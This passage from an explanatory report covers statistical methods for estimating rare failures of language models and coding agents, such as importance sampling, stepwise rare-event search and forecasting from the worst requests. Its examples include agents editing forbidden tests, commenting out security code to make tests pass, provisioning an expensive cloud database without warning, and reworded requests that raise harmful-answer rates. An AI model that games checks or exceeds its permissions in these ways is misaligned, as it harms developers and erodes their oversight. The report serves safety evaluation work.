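|---|---|---|
| Trials to find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
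| Trials to find one failure, guided testing | 5 | 33 |
| Trials to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Trials to estimate the failure rate, guided testing | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. In the last two rows, the estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. For the humanoid, guidance made finding a failure about 3,100 times faster but estimating the rate only 34 times faster. A search can stop at the first failure, but an estimate has to cover every important way of failing.

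The method would have missed failures unlike those of the earlier agents. Uesato and colleagues warn that if the network underestimates the risk of some starting conditions, the estimated failure rate will often be too low. To guard against this, they suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing. Their simulators also drew starting conditions from a known distribution, which testers of coding agents don't have.

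*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that any red-teaming method can become importance sampling if the tester can compute the weights, p(x)/q(x). When a language model writes the audit, q(x), the probability that the auditor would produce the text x, is at least partly available because the model assigns a probability to every token it writes. The tester still lacks p(x), the probability that real users and tools would have produced the same text.

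Recorded traffic avoids this problem because a developer can measure how common each group of conversations is. Williams and colleagues suggest that a future version of replay could oversample risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling. If a classifier marks 1% of conversations as risky and half of the replays come from that group, each risky replay gets a weight of 0.02.

### Rare answers to the same request

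The weights can also be computed when the request is fixed and only the model's answer varies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) made unsafe versions of five open-weight models by changing their internal activations. They sampled answers from each unsafe version and weighted every answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it than the unsafe version was. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, while an event that rare would usually not appear at all in 500 ordinary samples.

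This method estimates P(failure | x) for one request x, but not p(x), the probability of that request. It also requires access to the model's internals, and the experiments covered only single answers from models that don't reason before answering.

Angell and colleagues also show that testing only one answer per request can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the likeliest next token. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Some of that increase could come from judge errors, since more answers give the judge more chances to mislabel a harmless one as harmful.

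### Reaching rare failures in steps

Another approach breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model writes an absurdly long answer. One prompt in ten produces more than 1,000 tokens, one in ten of those produces more than 2,000, and so on for five steps. The probability of passing all five steps is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. At each step, the method keeps the prompts that pass, makes small random changes to them, and keeps the changed versions that still pass. With 200 prompts per step, this takes about 1,000 trials, whereas random sampling would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance of seeing the event once.

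Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to measure overlong and repetitive answers. They tested ten open-weight models for both problems, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for overlong answers only. The method needs only prompts and responses, and sometimes as few as 200 trials. They drew random numbers and converted them into tokens using another language model's vocabulary, so that they could calculate p(x). Changing that other model changed the results substantially, so they describe their probabilities as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often these answers occur in deployment.

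The steps also require a score that rises gradually. Answer length does, but an agent either edits the forbidden test or doesn't, and Uesato and colleagues rejected this family of methods for that reason. A tester could give partial scores, for instance when the agent opens the test file or considers changing it, but these would help only if such behavior leads toward the edit.

Wu and Hilton tested several methods for estimating how often a language model produces a particular token when given random input. They used three small models and eight artificial input distributions, and compared the estimates with true probabilities measured from about 4.3 billion samples. These probabilities lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

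Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates. A second approach was less accurate but still better than plain sampling. It recorded the model's internal activations, split each into two parts, and recombined parts from different samples as if they were independent. This turns 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and it can assign a probability to an output that the search never triggered.

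In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling and recombination tend to err in opposite directions. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero. Recombination tends to overestimate because it treats the two parts as independent when they aren't. Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare event in steps, working through the model's activations instead of its input. It often did best when they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, recombination could do best because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer recombination.

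All these experiments concern single tokens and artificial text. They show that one can estimate very small probabilities when p(x) is specified exactly, but no one can specify p(x) exactly for an agent's sessions with customers.

### Extrapolating from the worst requests

A developer can also measure moderately rare failures and extrapolate to rarer ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with the probability p(x) that a given request x elicits the behavior. (This p is a failure probability, not a share of traffic.) They convert it to a score:

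**score(x) = −log(−log p(x))**

Under fairly general conditions, the highest score rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

In a made-up example, the worst request in 100 elicits the behavior 0.1% of the time, and the worst in 1,000 does so 1% of the time. −log p therefore falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst request in 10,000 will elicit the behavior about 5% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%. A small error in the test can change the forecast a great deal. If the second measurement had been 0.5% instead of 1%, the last forecast would be about 4% instead of 13%.

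Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous substances, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence rather than the probability of any harmful answer.

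The same method forecast how often an assistant would choose a misaligned answer, such as one in which it seeks power, under different system prompts. The assistant answered multiple-choice questions, so the results may not apply to what an agent does with real tools.

The method assumes that test requests come from the same distribution as deployment requests. If a language model writes the test requests, the forecast applies to further requests from that model, not to requests from real users. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test requests from past traffic or a small beta test instead, but usage can change after those requests are collected, as it can with replay.

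According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce trains models to write realistic prompts that elicit a chosen behavior, and calculates a lower bound on how often and how strongly responses show it. A high bound is informative, but a low one may only mean that the search missed the prompts that matter. Like the other estimates, the bound depends on which prompts count as realistic and how much weight each gets.

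### The frequency of one discovered failure

Most audits give a developer a single transcript and no p(x). As Jones and colleagues note, a search can find failures too rare ever to arise in practice. The exact transcript will almost certainly never recur, so the developer has to estimate the frequency of the class it belongs to:

**failures per session ≈ (class's share of sessions) × (failure rate across variants within the class)**

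Anthropic's "abstractive red-teaming" searches from the start for descriptions of classes of user requests to which the target often responds badly. Each description covers many possible requests, because single prompts found by optimization are unlikely to appear in the same form in real use.

The answer depends heavily on how broadly the class is defined. The figures below are invented, and the third row uses the same class as the replay example.

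| Class of situation | Sessions per million | Failure rate within the class | Failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plotting library, impossible test, test edits forbidden | 0.1 | 90% | 0.09 |
| Any project, impossible test, test edits forbidden | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Any project, any test that still fails, test edits forbidden | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| Any project, any obstacle, edits to some file forbidden | 5,000 | 4% | 200 |

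The estimates differ by a factor of more than 2,000, but all of them are right because each counts a different set of failures. The last includes forbidden edits to files that aren't tests. The share and the failure rate must describe the same class. Multiplying the share in the last row by the failure rate in the first gives 4,500 per million, which is more than 20 times too high.

A sensible class is the widest one in which the failures share a cause and would probably need the same fix. The last row is the relevant one if the agent ignores prohibitions whenever it gets stuck, and the second row is relevant if it edits only tests that are really wrong. Removing elements of the scenario one at a time, as described earlier, helps a developer decide between them.

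The variants should differ in the ways real sessions do. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful requests in 25 ways without changing their meaning. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 10 million to 28% with the worst rewording. Few requests may be that sensitive to wording, but the example shows why repeating one version many times is a poor way to estimate a class's failure rate.

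With a budget of 1,000 runs, running 1,000 variants once each is usually better than running ten variants 100 times each. If the agent always fails on one variant in 20 and never on the rest, a sample of ten variants has a 60% chance of including none that fail. The developer should also leave out the original transcript, which the search selected because the agent failed.

An auditor that writes the variants may get their proportions wrong. Suppose the agent fails in 40% of variants where the user keeps pressing for a passing test, and in 10% of the others. If the auditor writes half the variants with a persistent user, the measured rate is 25%. If only 5% of real users are that persistent, the correct rate is 11.5%. A developer who knows the real proportion can correct the measured rate by weighting the variants, as in importance sampling.

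Anthropic's tool Bloom automates much of the work of estimating this second factor. It generates different scenarios for a chosen behavior and reports the share of runs in which a judge's score exceeds a threshold. That rate applies only to Bloom's own mix of scenarios. Estimating the rate in deployment also requires comparing that mix with real use and multiplying by the class's share of traffic.

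The estimated share of traffic can have the larger error. Suppose a classifier searches a million sessions for a class with 200 members. If it finds all 200 but also wrongly matches one in 1,000 of the other sessions, it will return about 1,200 sessions, of which only a sixth belong to the class. Reading 100 randomly chosen matches would reveal this. To find out how many members the classifier missed, someone also has to read sessions it rejected, preferably ones it nearly accepted.

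Someone without access to traffic can start from a tolerable failure rate and calculate how rare the class would have to be to stay below it. If the agent fails in 15% of variants and the developer can tolerate one failure per million sessions, the class would have to arise in fewer than about 7 sessions per million. People who know the product may be able to judge whether it is that rare, even if they couldn't have estimated the frequency directly.

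### Matching against real incidents

A developer can check a discovered failure without relying on simulation by searching incident records for reports in which the same kind of instruction, obstacle and action occurred together, even if the project and wording differed. Al Hasan and Biswas's collection contains several partial matches for the forbidden test edit. Constraint violations are among its most common categories, and more than 65% of its incidents happened during bug fixing or setup and configuration. In one incident, an agent got past failing tests by commenting out security code. That report supports the claim that agents take improper shortcuts to make tests pass, but it doesn't show an agent editing a test it had been told not to change.

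A match shows that something similar has happened, which may be enough to dismiss the objection that a scenario is absurd. It doesn't show how often it happens, because no one knows how many sessions the reports came from. Loose matching also makes the check too easy to pass, because almost any coding agent failure will resemble something in a collection that covers 33 types of risk.

The lack of a match is weak evidence. If a failure occurs in 30 of every million sessions, and one affected developer in 1,000 files a public report, there will be about one report for every 33 million sessions. Al Hasan and Biswas also used issues from only 13 projects and had language models narrow them to 789 before people read them, so the reviewers probably never saw some real failures.

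A lack of public reports is stronger evidence against an estimated failure rate when the rate is high and the damage is obvious. If an audit suggests that an agent deletes a customer's database in 1% of sessions, ten million sessions should have produced about 100,000 deletions. Even if only one victim in 1,000 complained publicly, there would be around 100 reports. Finding none would suggest an error in the simulation, the judge or the class's estimated share of traffic.

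This reasoning works poorly for damage that people don't notice. In one of Al Hasan and Biswas's incidents, a coding agent set up an expensive cloud database for a small development project without warning. The developer found out six months later, from a bill for $2,400.
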